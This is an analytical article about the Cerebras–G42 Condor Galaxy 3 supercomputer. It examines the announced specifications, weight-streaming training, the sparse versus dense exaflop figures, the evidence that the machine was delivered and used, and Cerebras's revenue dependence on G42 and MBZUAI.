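# Condor Galaxy 3: the Cerebras–G42 AI supercomputer in Dallas

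## Who ordered Condor Galaxy 3 and what was announced

Condor Galaxy 3 (CG-3) is an artificial intelligence supercomputer in Dallas, Texas. It consists of 64 CS-3 computers, each built around a single very large chip, and its makers put its theoretical peak performance at 8 exaflops. Cerebras Systems, the Californian company that designs the CS-3 and its chip, and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, announced the project on 13 March 2024. CG-3 is the third machine in a network that the two companies named Condor Galaxy, after a spiral galaxy 212 million light-years from Earth.

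An exaflop is a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second, and a petaflop is a thousandth of that. Cerebras and G42 wanted this computing power mainly for training, in which a computer processes large amounts of data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Inference comes later, when the finished model produces answers. Cerebras marketed the chip in CG-3 as a training chip. The data centre trade publication DCD reported in March 2024 that Cerebras would install Qualcomm chips for inference next to its own training supercomputers.

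### The two companies

Cerebras, based in Sunnyvale, began selling computers around 2019 as an alternative to those that run on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that dominate AI computing. A Cerebras chip takes up almost a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many separate chips. The company was still private when it announced CG-3. It went public two years later, pricing its shares at $185 on 13 May 2026, the day before trading on Nasdaq was due to start (Cerebras, 2026). In December 2026, Cerebras and Nvidia announced a multiyear collaboration on inference for AI agents.

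G42 is short for Group 42. According to a July 2023 profile by The Next Platform, a publication on high-performance computing, the group started in 2018 with 30 employees and backing from the United Arab Emirates government, and had since grown to more than 22,000 people in nine divisions. Its chairman, Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, was also the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 Cloud, the division that dealt with Cerebras, builds computing infrastructure for AI. G42 also had a research partner, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate university in Abu Dhabi.

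Converge Digest lists G42 among the investors in Cerebras, so the buyer of the Condor Galaxy machines also owned part of the company that sold them.

### The plan of July 2023

CG-3 was originally planned as one of nine linked supercomputers that Cerebras and G42 announced on 20 July 2023. The nine were to have a combined 36 exaflops, or 4 exaflops each, and to come online by the end of 2024. Each would have 64 CS-2 computers, the predecessor of the CS-3, for a total of 576. The first three would be in the United States and work together as one distributed 12-exaflop system, and the other six would be at sites around the world (Shilov, 2023, *Cerebras to Enable 'Condor Galaxy' Network of AI Supercomputers*).

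Cerebras and G42 gave different dates in their versions of the same announcement. Cerebras promised CG-2 and CG-3 for early 2024, while G42 promised both by the end of 2023. Flaherty's *Cerebras delivers 4exaFLOP AI supercomputer* includes a roadmap with the three-machine stage due by mid-2024.

The planned sites also changed. The Next Platform reported that CG-2 would go to Austin, Texas, and CG-3 to Asheville, North Carolina, and SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems debuts powerful Condor Galaxy supercomputer to rival Nvidia* (2023) lists the same two cities. CG-2 went to California instead, and the companies announced CG-3 for Dallas. They gave no reason for either change in their announcements.

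It is less clear how firm the order for CG-3 was in 2023. Nellis and Hu reported for Reuters, in *Cerebras Systems signs $100 million AI supercomputer deal with UAE's G42*, that Cerebras said G42 had agreed to buy three Condor Galaxy systems. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, told them that a contract of about $100 million covered the first. But Feldman also told The Next Platform that G42 was so far funding only the first phase of the project, which was a part of CG-1. The two accounts are compatible if G42 had committed to three machines in principle and planned to pay for them in stages. In that case, G42 had agreed to buy CG-3 by July 2023 but had not yet funded it.

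The same caution applies to the $900 million figure often given for the project. The Next Platform calculated it by assuming that all the later machines would cost as much as the first. Shilov put the total at over $900 million, and by March 2024 DCD was writing of "a $900 million deal with G42". These reports are not good evidence that G42 signed a contract of that size.

### The first two machines

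CG-1 and CG-2 are the best guide to what CG-3 would have been under the original plan. Each has 64 CS-2 computers and a stated performance of 4 exaflops. The Cerebras chips in each system have about 54 million cores, or small processing units, and the ordinary AMD server processors that feed data to those chips have another 72,704.

CG-1 is in Santa Clara, California, in a data centre owned by the hosting company Colovore. It was the first dedicated AI supercomputer that Cerebras agreed to both build and run for a partner. Customers rent time on it as a cloud service. Cerebras stressed that it operates the machine under American law, so that "adversary states" cannot use it.

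The companies built CG-1 in two halves, with 32 of its 64 computers running when they announced it in July 2023 and the rest by November. Feldman told ZDNET in *AI pioneer Cerebras is having 'a monster year' in hybrid AI computing* that CG-1 had taken 70 days to complete. In November, G42 announced that the partners had "broken ground" on CG-2, also in California, and DCD reported it as complete in March 2024, about four months later. These are short times for a supercomputer, and they make a date a few months out for CG-3 look reasonable.

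In November 2023, the plan for CG-3 had not changed. ZDNET wrote that it would add 64 machines and 4 exaflops, bringing the network total to 12 exaflops, and G42 still expected to have 576 CS-2s across all nine sites.

### The announcement of 13 March 2024

Four months later, Cerebras and G42 announced CG-3, which would have the same number of computers and twice the stated performance. It would use the CS-3 computer in place of the CS-2. The CS-3 houses the Wafer-Scale Engine 3 (WSE-3), a new chip that Cerebras introduced the same day.

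| | CG-3 as planned in 2023 | CG-3 as announced in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 64 CS-2 | 64 CS-3 |
| Stated peak | 4 exaflops | 8 exaflops |
| Cores | 54 million | 58 million |
| Site | Asheville, North Carolina (press reports) | Dallas, Texas |
| Availability | early 2024 | second quarter of 2024 |
| Network total with CG-3 | 12 exaflops | 16 exaflops |

The headline figures for Condor Galaxy 3 are those of one chip multiplied by 64. Cerebras rates the WSE-3 at 125 petaflops, which gives 8,000 petaflops, or 8 exaflops, for the cluster. Each chip has 900,000 cores, for a total of 57.6 million, which Cerebras rounded up to 58 million. The older chip had 850,000 cores, so the core count rose by only about 6 per cent while the stated peak doubled. Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from each core doing more per second.

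Cerebras advertised the doubling as coming "at Same Power and Cost", a comparison of two of its own products based on peak figures. Andy Hock, then Cerebras's vice president of product, told DCD that one CS-3 uses 23 kilowatts. Sixty-four of them would draw about 1.5 megawatts, not counting the supporting servers.

Cerebras did not publish a price for CG-3 with the announcement. If a CS-3 really costs the same as a CS-2, CG-3 may have cost about as much as CG-1, which had a $100 million contract. DCD noted that Cerebras had never disclosed the cost of its chips, but reported an estimate of $2 million to $3 million each, or $128 million to $192 million for 64. Both figures are outside guesses, though they are within about a factor of two of each other.

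The new chip also reduced the number of machines needed to reach the nine-machine plan's target of 36 exaflops. With 8 exaflops already in place, four machines of CG-3's size would have been enough to pass the target, whereas the old plan needed seven more machines. Cerebras repeated neither the number nine nor the 36-exaflop target in its announcements that day. Feldman said that CG-3 and "follow-on supercomputers" would together deliver "tens of exaflops", without giving a number of machines or a date.

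### What each partner wanted from it

G42 said little about its specific aims for CG-3. Kiril Evtimov, its group chief technology officer, said in March 2024 that the machine served a joint vision of "transforming the worldwide inventory of AI compute". G42 had been more specific about the whole network in 2023, when it told Reuters that it planned to sell AI computing services to health care and energy companies. SiliconANGLE reported that G42 would also use the machines for its own projects. Talal AlKaissi, the head of G42 Cloud, expected to have spare capacity, which he hoped to sell wholesale with Cerebras to developers of open-source AI, especially in the United States. In November 2023 Evtimov said that large datasets in investments and climate studies also required training capacity.

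The machines gave Cerebras a way to sell in bulk. Feldman told ZDNET that customers no longer wanted one or two computers for a week and now preferred time on 16 of them for a few hours. Cerebras could therefore make "fewer, bigger deals" for hardware and concentrate on running its own cloud. He told The Next Platform that he had not thought of building a cloud when he started the company, but that it had turned out better than selling equipment into other firms' data centres, because Cerebras could choose standard switches and storage instead of fitting its systems around a customer's old ones. The Next Platform argued that every AI hardware startup also needed to prove itself by putting real machines to real work, which takes a wealthy partner.

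Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE in 2023 that most businesses wanted small models trained on their own data, and that he did not see much need for such massive supercomputers if the market was going that way. His colleague Holger Mueller welcomed the competition for Nvidia but called Cerebras's platform "largely untested". Thurai's doubt applies mainly to the spare capacity that the partners hoped to resell, because G42 was paying for the machines and had its own uses in mind. GamesBeat's *Cerebras breaks ground on Condor Galaxy 3*, which drew on an interview with Feldman, reported that CG-3 was "going to G42".

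### What was done by then and what was still a promise

When Condor Galaxy 3 was announced, Cerebras and G42 had 8 exaflops in place, all in CG-1 and CG-2. Cerebras also named several language models trained on Condor Galaxy, including the Arabic and English model Jais-30B. These models must have been trained on the earlier machines.

CG-3 was still under construction. The companies wrote that they "break ground" on it, that it "will deliver" 8 exaflops and that it "will be available in Q2 2024". "We're now building the third Condor Galaxy machine," Hock told DCD. "Break ground" is probably a figure of speech, since the partners had also used it for CG-2 and had installed CG-1 in a hosting company's existing building. Cerebras did not name the Dallas data centre or say who would operate CG-3, although it had said who would operate CG-1.

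Cerebras wrote in the announcement that CG-3 "brings the current total of the Condor Galaxy network to 16 exaFLOPs", which is easy to misread as meaning that the new machine was already running. In its separate announcement of the WSE-3 the same day, Cerebras (2024) described CG-3 as under construction and quoted Evtimov as expecting that it "will soon bring" the total to 16. Everything else the companies made public that day fits the second wording, so the network's actual total in March 2024 was 8 exaflops.

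Cerebras had previously described unfinished capacity as if it already existed. In July 2023 it wrote that CG-1 "has 4 exaFLOPs" when half of the computers were not yet in place. In April 2024, at the start of the quarter in which CG-3 was due, its *Condor Galaxy* web page gave the network's capacity as "over 16 ExaFLOPs" and listed CG-3 next to the two finished machines. A present-tense capacity figure from Cerebras is therefore weak evidence that the hardware was running at the time.

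## How the machine works and what "8 exaflops" measures

Condor Galaxy 3 can reach 8 exaflops only on calculations in which about seven of every eight multiplications involve a zero. Its chips skip those multiplications, but Cerebras still counts them toward the 8 exaflops. On ordinary arithmetic the machine's peak is about 1 exaflop, and Cerebras's training claims imply a working rate of about 0.3 exaflops.

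### A chip made from a whole wafer

The WSE-3 is an uncut wafer with a grid of 84 identical blocks and wires crossing the strips where a saw would otherwise cut, as Xie, Nanos and Kan explain in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Cerebras's share prospectus of May 2026 gives the chip's area as 46,225 square millimetres, a square with sides of 21.5 centimetres. The chip has 44 gigabytes (GB) of memory and 4 trillion transistors, compared with 208 billion transistors in Nvidia's B200, a competing GPU.

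Cerebras spread the memory over the whole chip. Each core has 48 kilobytes of its own, next to its arithmetic circuits, and a router that connects it to its four neighbours. All the cores can read their own memory at the same time, which gives the WSE-3 a total memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second. A GPU keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, which hold more data but deliver it thousands of times more slowly.

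A chip this large is certain to have defects, so Cerebras makes about 970,000 cores on each wafer and enables 900,000 of them. It also adds spare connections so data can travel around a broken core (Cerebras, *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale*). According to Xie and colleagues, the upper wiring layers vary between batches of wafers to suit each batch's defects. This adds to the cost, but nearly every wafer ends up in a working computer.

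According to The Next Platform, each core does about twice as much work as its predecessor in the WSE-2 because it processes eight 16-bit numbers at once instead of four. Memory capacity grew by only 10 per cent and memory bandwidth by only 5 per cent.

### The CS-3 and its power draw

The CS-3 takes up a little less than half a rack, most of it equipment for powering and cooling one wafer. Twelve power supplies feed the wafer, and about 100 litres of coolant a minute carry the heat away. The silicon and the circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up. The difference is enough to crack a conventional package of this size, so Cerebras designed its own connector between them. Twelve 100-gigabit Ethernet links connect the wafer to the rest of the cluster.

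Estimates of the power draw range from the 23 kilowatts Cerebras gave DCD to about 27. Xie and colleagues put the wafer alone at 25 kilowatts, and ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) lists about 27 for the WSE-3 and 23 for the WSE-2. The highest estimate raises the total for CG-3's 64 computers from 1.5 to 1.7 megawatts, excluding the supporting servers and cooling plant. If ServeTheHome's numbers are right, Cerebras understated the new chip's power draw when it advertised it as the same as the old one's.

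### One training step

Cerebras trains large models by a method called weight streaming ("weights" are a model's parameters). For example, the larger version of Jais 2, an Arabic and English model trained on the older CG-1 and CG-2, has 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 140 GB, three times what a wafer can hold. But the model's 68 layers work one after another, and a single layer takes up only about 2 GB.

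*Jais 2* (2026) and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models on the Cerebras Wafer Scale*, describe the procedure on CS-2 computers. With CS-3s it goes like this:

1. Ordinary servers divide a batch of text among the 64 computers. Jais 2's team used batches of up to 1,920 passages, which makes 30 for each computer if all 64 take part.
2. MemoryX, a group of servers that stores all the weights, sends out the first layer. SwarmX, the network in between, copies it to every CS-3.
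3. Each CS-3 applies the layer to its own passages and keeps the results on the wafer. Then the next layer arrives, and so on to the last.
4. Each CS-3 compares the model's predictions with the real text and works back through the layers in reverse order. It calculates a gradient for every weight: a number that indicates how to change the weight to reduce the error.
5. SwarmX adds up the gradients from all 64 computers on their way back. MemoryX uses the sum to update the weights, and the next step begins.

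Every CS-3 runs the whole model, one layer at a time, so nobody has to divide the model among chips. Engineers who train a large model on GPUs give different GPUs different text, as Cerebras does with its CS-3s, but they usually also have to put different layers on different GPUs and split single layers among several. This takes a lot of programming. In its launch release for the CS-3, which TechPowerUp published in full, Cerebras wrote that a model the size of GPT-3 needed just 565 lines of code. Feldman told The Next Platform that users could also move a faulty model to a single computer and fix it there, leaving the rest of the cluster free for other work.

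MemoryX has to hold the weights, the gradients and the running averages used to update the weights. The Next Platform's figures for Cerebras's memory options work out at 50 bytes per parameter. Cerebras lists 108 terabytes of memory for CG-3, compared with 82 for each of the older machines. If all of that is MemoryX, CG-3 has room for a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters. The 24-trillion-parameter models in the CS-3's publicity would need eleven times as much memory.

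### What weight streaming costs

The disadvantage of weight streaming is that every weight has to enter every wafer twice per training step, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. The links into each wafer carry only 150 GB per second in total. A single Nvidia Blackwell GPU can exchange data with neighbouring GPUs six times as fast, and Xie and colleagues call this limited bandwidth the weakest part of Cerebras's design.

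Large batches avoid this problem, because a wafer with a lot of text to process stays busy while the next layer loads. To estimate roughly how large the batches must be, suppose each weight takes up 2 bytes, the links run at full speed, and the wafer performs 15.6 petaflops, its likely peak on ordinary arithmetic. Loading a weight twice then takes 27 trillionths of a second. Training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a wafer needs about 69,000 tokens per step to fill the loading time, whatever the size of the model. Together, 64 wafers need about 4.4 million tokens per step.

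Jais 2's larger batches contained up to 15.7 million tokens, so a cluster of CG-3's size should handle a model like that easily. At 2,048 computers, the largest cluster Cerebras offers, the same calculation gives 142 million tokens per step. A wafer running below its peak would need fewer, but the required batch size still seems to limit how far the method can scale for a single model.

Inference is harder still because a model generates each user's text one token at a time, which leaves too little computation per layer to cover the time spent loading the weights. For inference, Cerebras therefore keeps the weights on the wafers and, unlike in training, splits the model across them. Llama 3 70B takes up four WSE-3s.

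### How well it scales

The Jais 2 team found that four CS-2s ran a job roughly four times as fast as one, and that 64 "delivered close to a 64× speedup". The team included Cerebras staff, and the paper doesn't give the underlying timings. Still, one would expect this result from the design, because the computers exchange data during a step only through SwarmX, and each receives the same stream of weights however many there are.

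These measurements come from CG-1 and CG-2, not CG-3, and may not carry over exactly. A CS-3 does its share of the work about twice as fast as a CS-2 but has the same twelve network links, so it needs about twice as much text per step to stay busy.

Near-perfect scaling also doesn't show how fast a single computer is. Zhang and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, measured that on one CS-2. They trained GPT-3-style models of several sizes on a small sample of text and projected how long a full pass through a large public dataset would take. The projection for the 13-billion-parameter model was 4,939 hours. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that works out to a sustained 1.9 petaflops, and the projection for their 20-billion-parameter model gives the same rate. This is about a quarter of the 7.5 petaflops they give as the chip's peak. It is 3 per cent of the 62.5 petaflops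 per CS-2 implied by Cerebras's stated 4 exaflops for 64 machines.

### Where the 8 exaflops come from

CG-3's headline 8 exaflops is 64 times the WSE-3's 125 petaflops, which independent analysts agree is a "sparse" figure. A WSE-3 core can skip a multiplication when either number is zero, because the result will be zero. A sparse figure includes these skipped operations as if the chip had performed them, while a "dense" figure leaves them out.

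The analysts disagree about how large the adjustment should be. xpu.pub's *Cerebras WSE-3 Targets the Biggest AI Models with Twice WSE-2's FP16 Performance* (2024) and The Next Platform divide by ten, which gives 12.5 petaflops per chip and 0.8 exaflops for CG-3. Xie and colleagues divide by eight, which gives 15.6 petaflops per chip and almost exactly 1 exaflop for CG-3. They add that Cerebras used a factor of ten for the WSE-2, which may be why the other two divide by ten.

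The speed-up from sparsity is probably eightfold. The WSE-2 had 850,000 cores, each of which could multiply and add four pairs of numbers 1.1 billion times a second. That gives 7.5 petaflops, the dense peak that Zhang and colleagues list. The same calculation for the WSE-3, with 900,000 cores and eight pairs, gives 15.8 petaflops. For the dense peak to be 12.5 petaflops instead, Cerebras would have had to slow the chip's clock by a fifth, but The Next Platform thought the clock had become slightly faster. The launch release also mentions a speed-up from sparsity of "up to 8x". However, The Register estimated that the WSE-3 runs at 1.4 gigahertz, which would put the dense peak at 20 petaflops.

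How much of the factor of eight a user gets depends on the model. Most of the weights in an ordinary language model are not zero, so there is little to skip unless developers train the model to have zeros. Some have taken steps in that direction, such as the Jais 2 team, which chose a mathematical function that produces more zeros in parts of the network. The Next Platform put the practical range at two to ten times, depending on the data.

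Nvidia also quotes sparse figures, but they are only twice its dense ones, so comparisons between the two companies depend on which figure is used. Using its own guesses at system prices, The Next Platform estimated in March 2024 that Cerebras and Nvidia systems both cost about $25 million per sparse exaflop. Per dense exaflop, it estimated $234 million for Cerebras and $50 million for Nvidia. If Cerebras's dense performance is taken as one-eighth of its sparse performance, its figure falls to about $188 million, still nearly four times Nvidia's.

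Cerebras's web page for Condor Galaxy lists the 8 exaflops as "AI compute at FP16", meaning 16-bit numbers, and does not mention sparsity. Cerebras's specifications for its next computer, the CS-4, do include a footnote about sparsity in the version StorageReview reproduced in 2026.

### How long CG-3 would take to train a model

Training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token of text. For 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, that is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 operations. At 8 exaflops, CG-3 would finish in 29 hours.

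Cerebras's own training claim implies a much lower speed than the advertised peak. According to the launch release, 2,048 CS-3s could train "Llama 70B" from scratch in a day. At their stated peak of 256 exaflops, they would need less than an hour. The Next Platform identifies the model as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the same operation count applies. Completing those operations in 24 hours requires 9.7 exaflops from the whole cluster, or 4.7 petaflops per computer. That is 30 per cent of the dense peak and just under 4 per cent of the advertised one. If speed grows in proportion to the number of computers, CG-3 would sustain 0.3 exaflops and take 32 days to train the same model.

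| Assumption | CG-3's rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Stated (sparse) peak | 8 exaflops | 29 hours |
| Dense peak, dividing by eight | 1 exaflop | 9.7 days |
| Rate implied by Cerebras's one-day claim | 0.30 exaflops | 32 days |
| A quarter of the dense peak, as on the CS-2 | 0.25 exaflops | 39 days |

The last two rows are close to each other despite coming from quite different evidence, which is some reason to trust them. The one-day claim was almost certainly a projection, since xpu.pub reported at the time that CS-3 systems would be available by midyear. It may also overstate how well performance scales to 2,048 computers, in which case 64 of them would take somewhat less than 32 days. The 39-day estimate applies results from a test of small models on the older chip to the new one. Cerebras had not published results from MLPerf, the industry's standard speed test, when the CS-3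 came out.

### CG-3 next to the hardware of 2026

Condor Galaxy 3 is small by 2026 standards. Its peak dense performance equals that of about 1,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading GPU when Cerebras announced the supercomputer. The Next Platform expected Meta to have bought 500,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

Newer GPUs are harder to compare because Nvidia rates them with 4-bit numbers. Xie and colleagues give 13.5 petaflops for a B300 in that format. Halving the number size has usually at least doubled a GPU's speed, so a B300 should manage at most about 3.4 petaflops with 16-bit numbers. By that estimate, matching CG-3's dense peak would take about 300 B300s, or somewhat more, and a cluster of 100,000 would have up to 340 times that peak.

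Comparing systems by electrical power avoids the problem of number formats. OpenAI has agreed to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity, spread over several years and sites. That is more than 400 times the power that CG-3's 64 computers draw.

The CS-4, which Cerebras introduced in August 2026, can be compared directly with CG-3 because both ratings are for sparse 16-bit arithmetic. One CS-4 fills a rack, holds three wafers and has a stated peak of 750 petaflops. Eleven racks of CS-4s would exceed CG-3's 8 exaflops, while CG-3's 64 CS-3s need 32 racks at two per rack. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* gives the dense figure as a tenth of the sparse one, so the disagreement over the ratio of sparse to dense performance continues, but it affects both machines equally.

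The CS-4 mostly saves floor space. Its chip has the same design as the WSE-3 but runs at twice the clock speed and needs about twice the power. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) estimates that a rack will draw 125 to 135 kilowatts. Eleven racks would use about 1.4 to 1.5 megawatts, only slightly less than CG-3's computers. Cerebras advertises up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3 (Cerebras, *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*), but that claim is about inference, which it designed the CS-4 to do. G42 ordered CG-3 for training, for which the arithmetic per watt has hardly changed.

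## Evidence of delivery and of models trained on it

Cerebras probably installed Condor Galaxy 3, but neither Cerebras nor G42 appears to have published when it began operating. The best public evidence that a training computer is in use is usually a paper about a model trained on it. The papers and model cards for the main models from G42 and MBZUAI credit CG-1 and CG-2, even for training runs that took place after CG-3 was due in the second quarter of 2024.

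### The missing start date

*Cerebras and G42 launches Condor Galaxy 3*, a DQ Channels trade report on the March 2024 announcement, describes CG-3 as "now operational in Dallas, Texas". This is almost certainly a mistake, probably from misreading the companies' "current total" of 16 exaflops.

Cerebras's later web pages are somewhat better evidence. Its *AI Supercomputers* page describes CG-3 as "delivering 8 exaFLOPs" in Dallas and invites customers to train their next model on Condor Galaxy. The text probably dates from 2025, because it includes a forecast for the end of that year. The main reason to think CG-3 exists is that it would be odd for Cerebras to keep advertising a machine it had never finished. But the page also repeats G42's quotation from the March 2024 announcement, so Cerebras may have reused old text without checking the state of the machine.

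CS-3 computers were working by May 2024. *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024), a study of language models in which many weights are zero, reports a test of how much time the CS-3 saves by skipping zeros in a large matrix multiplication. The test needs only one CS-3, so it doesn't show that Cerebras had connected 64 of them in Dallas.

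Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a dataset of AI supercomputers, has a useful standard for delivery. It classes a cluster as existing if it believes more than 80 per cent of the chips are available for training. For CG-3, that means at least 52 of the 64 computers. Cerebras reported how many computers were available in CG-1 when it was half finished, but its web pages on CG-3 list only the full 64.

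### Who owns and runs it

G42 probably owns CG-3, and Cerebras probably operates it. In a prospectus filed in September 2024, Cerebras wrote that it sold computing time through its own cloud and through the "Condor Galaxy Cloud owned by Group 42 Holding". A company that owns a cloud service usually owns the computers behind it, but this description doesn't cover individual machines.

The evidence about who operates CG-3 is also indirect. Flaherty reported in 2023 that Cerebras managed CG-1 for G42, and extending that arrangement to the next machines would have been natural. On its Condor Galaxy page, Cerebras listed CG-3 with the two older clusters and offered customers "one or 64 systems via the Cerebras Cloud". To sell this access, Cerebras would need at least some control over who uses the computers and when. But the offer was for the network as a whole, so Cerebras could have met it using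 only CG-1 and CG-2.

Neither partner seems to have named the data centre. In the prospectus, Cerebras refers to "our colocation facilities", meaning rented space in other companies' data centres. CG-1 is in such a facility, and CG-3 may well be too.

### The Dallas inference site

Since 2025 Cerebras has also listed Dallas among its sites for inference. No public source establishes whether this is the same installation as CG-3.

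On its supercomputer page, Cerebras describes CG-3 and its inference service separately. The inference service is to have "thousands" of CS-3s in eight data centres, six of them new. Cerebras doesn't name the eight there, so CG-3's building could be one of the two older ones, or it could have nothing to do with the inference service.

Cerebras could have used CG-3 for inference without changing the computers. According to the 2024 prospectus, customers can configure Cerebras supercomputers for training, inference or both. A model such as Llama 3 70B takes up four wafers, so CG-3 has room for 16 copies. A switch to inference would explain why CG-3 is missing from the training papers, but there is no direct evidence that it happened.

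### Models and the machines that trained them

The first well-documented run on Condor Galaxy trained the original Jais. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) reports that all training and experiments took place on CG-1, with 16 of its CS-2s used for the final runs. In its 2024 prospectus, Cerebras wrote that G42 had cut the training time of a 13-billion-parameter Arabic model, evidently Jais, from 68 days on a GPU cluster to four. This comparison means little without the size of the GPU cluster. The prospectus also mentions a 30-billion-parameter successor trained on 1.6 trillion tokens. Both models are from 2023, so several months after CG-3 was due, Cerebras was still using earlier work as its example of what G42 had achieved.

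Other early models were also released too early to have been trained on CG-3. A January 2024 Business Wire release credits Condor Galaxy with the multilingual FLOR models and BTLM-3B-8K, a 3-billion-parameter model, but the only Condor Galaxy system it describes is CG-1.

The later models are more informative because CG-3 could in principle have trained them. One is Sherkala, an 8-billion-parameter Kazakh model from MBZUAI, Cerebras and G42's Inception. Its developers trained it on 45.3 billion tokens with 16 CS-2s in CG-2, according to Inception's model card, *Llama-3.1-Sherkala-8B-Chat*. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, so the run took place after CG-3's promised date.

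The same three organisations also made Nanda, a pair of Hindi and English models. *Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat* (Choudhury, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smaller model was trained and tuned entirely on CG-2. *Nanda Family* (Singh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for both that model and an 87-billion-parameter version. To make the larger model, the developers added 20 layers to the 80 in Llama 3.1 70B and trained only the new ones, on 65 billion tokens of Hindi and a similar amount of English. This run, too, must have taken place after July 2024.

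*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) also used CG-2 to study curriculum learning, in which developers choose the order of a model's training text.

The Jais 2 project, the largest of these, used about 2.2 trillion tokens of training text. *Jais 2* came out in August 2026, more than two years after CG-3 was due, but it credits CG-1 and CG-2, with up to 64 CS-2s in use. The team used Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs for the last stage, a form of reinforcement learning.

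| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Machine | Computers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | 13 billion | – | CG-1 | 16 CS-2s in final runs |
| Sherkala | 8 billion | 45.3 billion | CG-2 | 16 CS-2s |
| Nanda-10B | 10 billion | 65 billion Hindi, plus English | CG-2 | – |
| Nanda-87B | 87 billion | 65 billion Hindi, plus English | CG-2 | – |
| Jais 2 | 8 billion and 70 billion | about 2.2 trillion | CG-1 and CG-2 | up to 64 CS-2s |

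News reports and press releases are often less specific than the papers. Cerebras credits only "Condor Galaxy" in *Inception and MBZUAI launch SHERKALA transforming the LLM landscape for Kazakhstan*, as does Outlook Business in *Abu Dhabi's G42 Launches Largest Hindi Language AI Model, NANDA 87B*. Both models' developers credit CG-2. Although CG-3 was the newest and fastest machine in the network, an unnumbered "Condor Galaxy" credit is therefore no evidence that anyone used it.

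The papers aren't perfectly reliable on this point either, because the teams copied hardware descriptions from one paper to the next. *Beyond Random Sampling* describes CG-2 in almost the same words as Singh and colleagues. *Jais 2* repeats a line from the 2023 Jais paper calling the CS-2's chip the "most powerful AI processor currently available", which stopped being true when Cerebras introduced the WSE-3. A team could have changed machines and still copied the old description. But the Jais 2 team updated much of the rest, including the names of the clusters, the number of computers and the use of GPUs at the end, so the credits to the older machines are probably correct.

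### Why a missing credit proves little

A paper that credits a machine is good evidence that somebody used it, but a machine may be used without appearing in any paper, because companies rarely publish their commercial training runs and almost never disclose which computers answer their users' questions. For example, Jais 2's developers offer the 70-billion-parameter version as a chat app that runs on Cerebras hardware at up to 2,000 tokens per second, but they don't identify the installation.

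Published results can leave out much of a supercomputer's use, as CG-2 shows. If each CS-2 sustains 1.9 petaflops, the rate implied by the University of Southern California tests, and the developers trained every layer, Sherkala would have taken about 20 hours on 16 computers. With all 64 computers, Nanda-10B would have taken about 18 hours and Nanda-87B about six and a half days. The Nanda models probably took less time, since the team trained only the added layers. The final runs for all three models add up to little more than a week of CG-2's full capacity. The teams will have spent more time on experiments, but a reader with only these three results could easily conclude that CG-2 had been idle for most of its life.

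The models also come from a small group of users. MBZUAI, Inception and Cerebras worked together on Sherkala, Nanda and Jais 2, with many of the same people involved. The papers would be the same if G42 had given that group time on the older clusters and kept CG-3 for other customers.

Jais 2 is harder to explain this way, because CG-3 would have been much faster. On the same assumptions, training the 70-billion-parameter version would take about 88 days on 64 CS-2s and 36 to 43 days on CG-3, depending on which of the two estimates of CG-3's working speed is right. A team with access to both would have had a strong reason to choose CG-3, unless it had begun before CG-3 was ready or didn't want to move a run that was already working. So Jais 2 is some evidence that CG-3 was late or busy with other work, but not enough to tell which.

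G42 and MBZUAI have released other models, including the K2 family, and the documentation for one of them may credit CG-3. A single model card naming the machine and the number of CS-3s used would be enough to confirm that someone had trained a model on it.

### The machines planned after CG-3

There is no clear public evidence that Cerebras and G42 built any of the six machines, CG-4 to CG-9, that were to follow CG-3 under the 2023 plan.

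The only hint is that Cerebras raised its figure for the whole network from "over 16" exaflops to "over 20" in what appears to be a later version of its Condor Galaxy page. The first three machines account for 16, which leaves at least 4 unexplained. That is the stated peak of 32 CS-3s, or of another cluster the size of CG-1. Cerebras could have started a fourth machine, enlarged an existing one, or counted computers it had yet to install, as it did with CG-1. It doesn't name a CG-4 on the page, and on its supercomputer page it still describes CG-3 as doubling the network's capacity, which is true only if the total is 16.

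Even if the higher figure is right, the network has reached only a little over half of the 36 exaflops the partners promised for 2024.

In 2026 there were also reports of a new Cerebras and G42 supercomputer in India. The original plan put the six later machines at sites around the world, but it is unclear whether the Indian machine belongs to the Condor Galaxy series, or whether it has started operating.

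## What securities filings show about Cerebras's growth and dependence on G42

Cerebras's annual revenue grew about twentyfold between 2022 and 2025, and most of the money came from Abu Dhabi. G42 supplied more than four-fifths of revenue in 2023 and 2024. Its share fell to 24 per cent in 2025, but mainly because MBZUAI, a related party of G42, became an even larger customer.

### Who paid for the growth

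The table combines data from Cerebras's 2024 and 2026 prospectuses and its *Form 10-Q* (2026), which covers the first quarter of 2026. The dollar amounts for each customer are approximate because they are calculated from percentages of total revenue.

| Period | Revenue | G42 | MBZUAI | Both together | All other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $24.6M | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 | $78.7M | $65.3M (83%) | – | – | $13.4M |
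| First half of 2024 | $136.4M | $119.1M (87%) | – | – | $17.3M |
| 2024 | $290.3M | $246.8M (85%) | – | – | $43.5M |
| 2025 | $510.0M | $122.4M (24%) | $316.2M (62%) | $438.6M (86%) | $71.4M |
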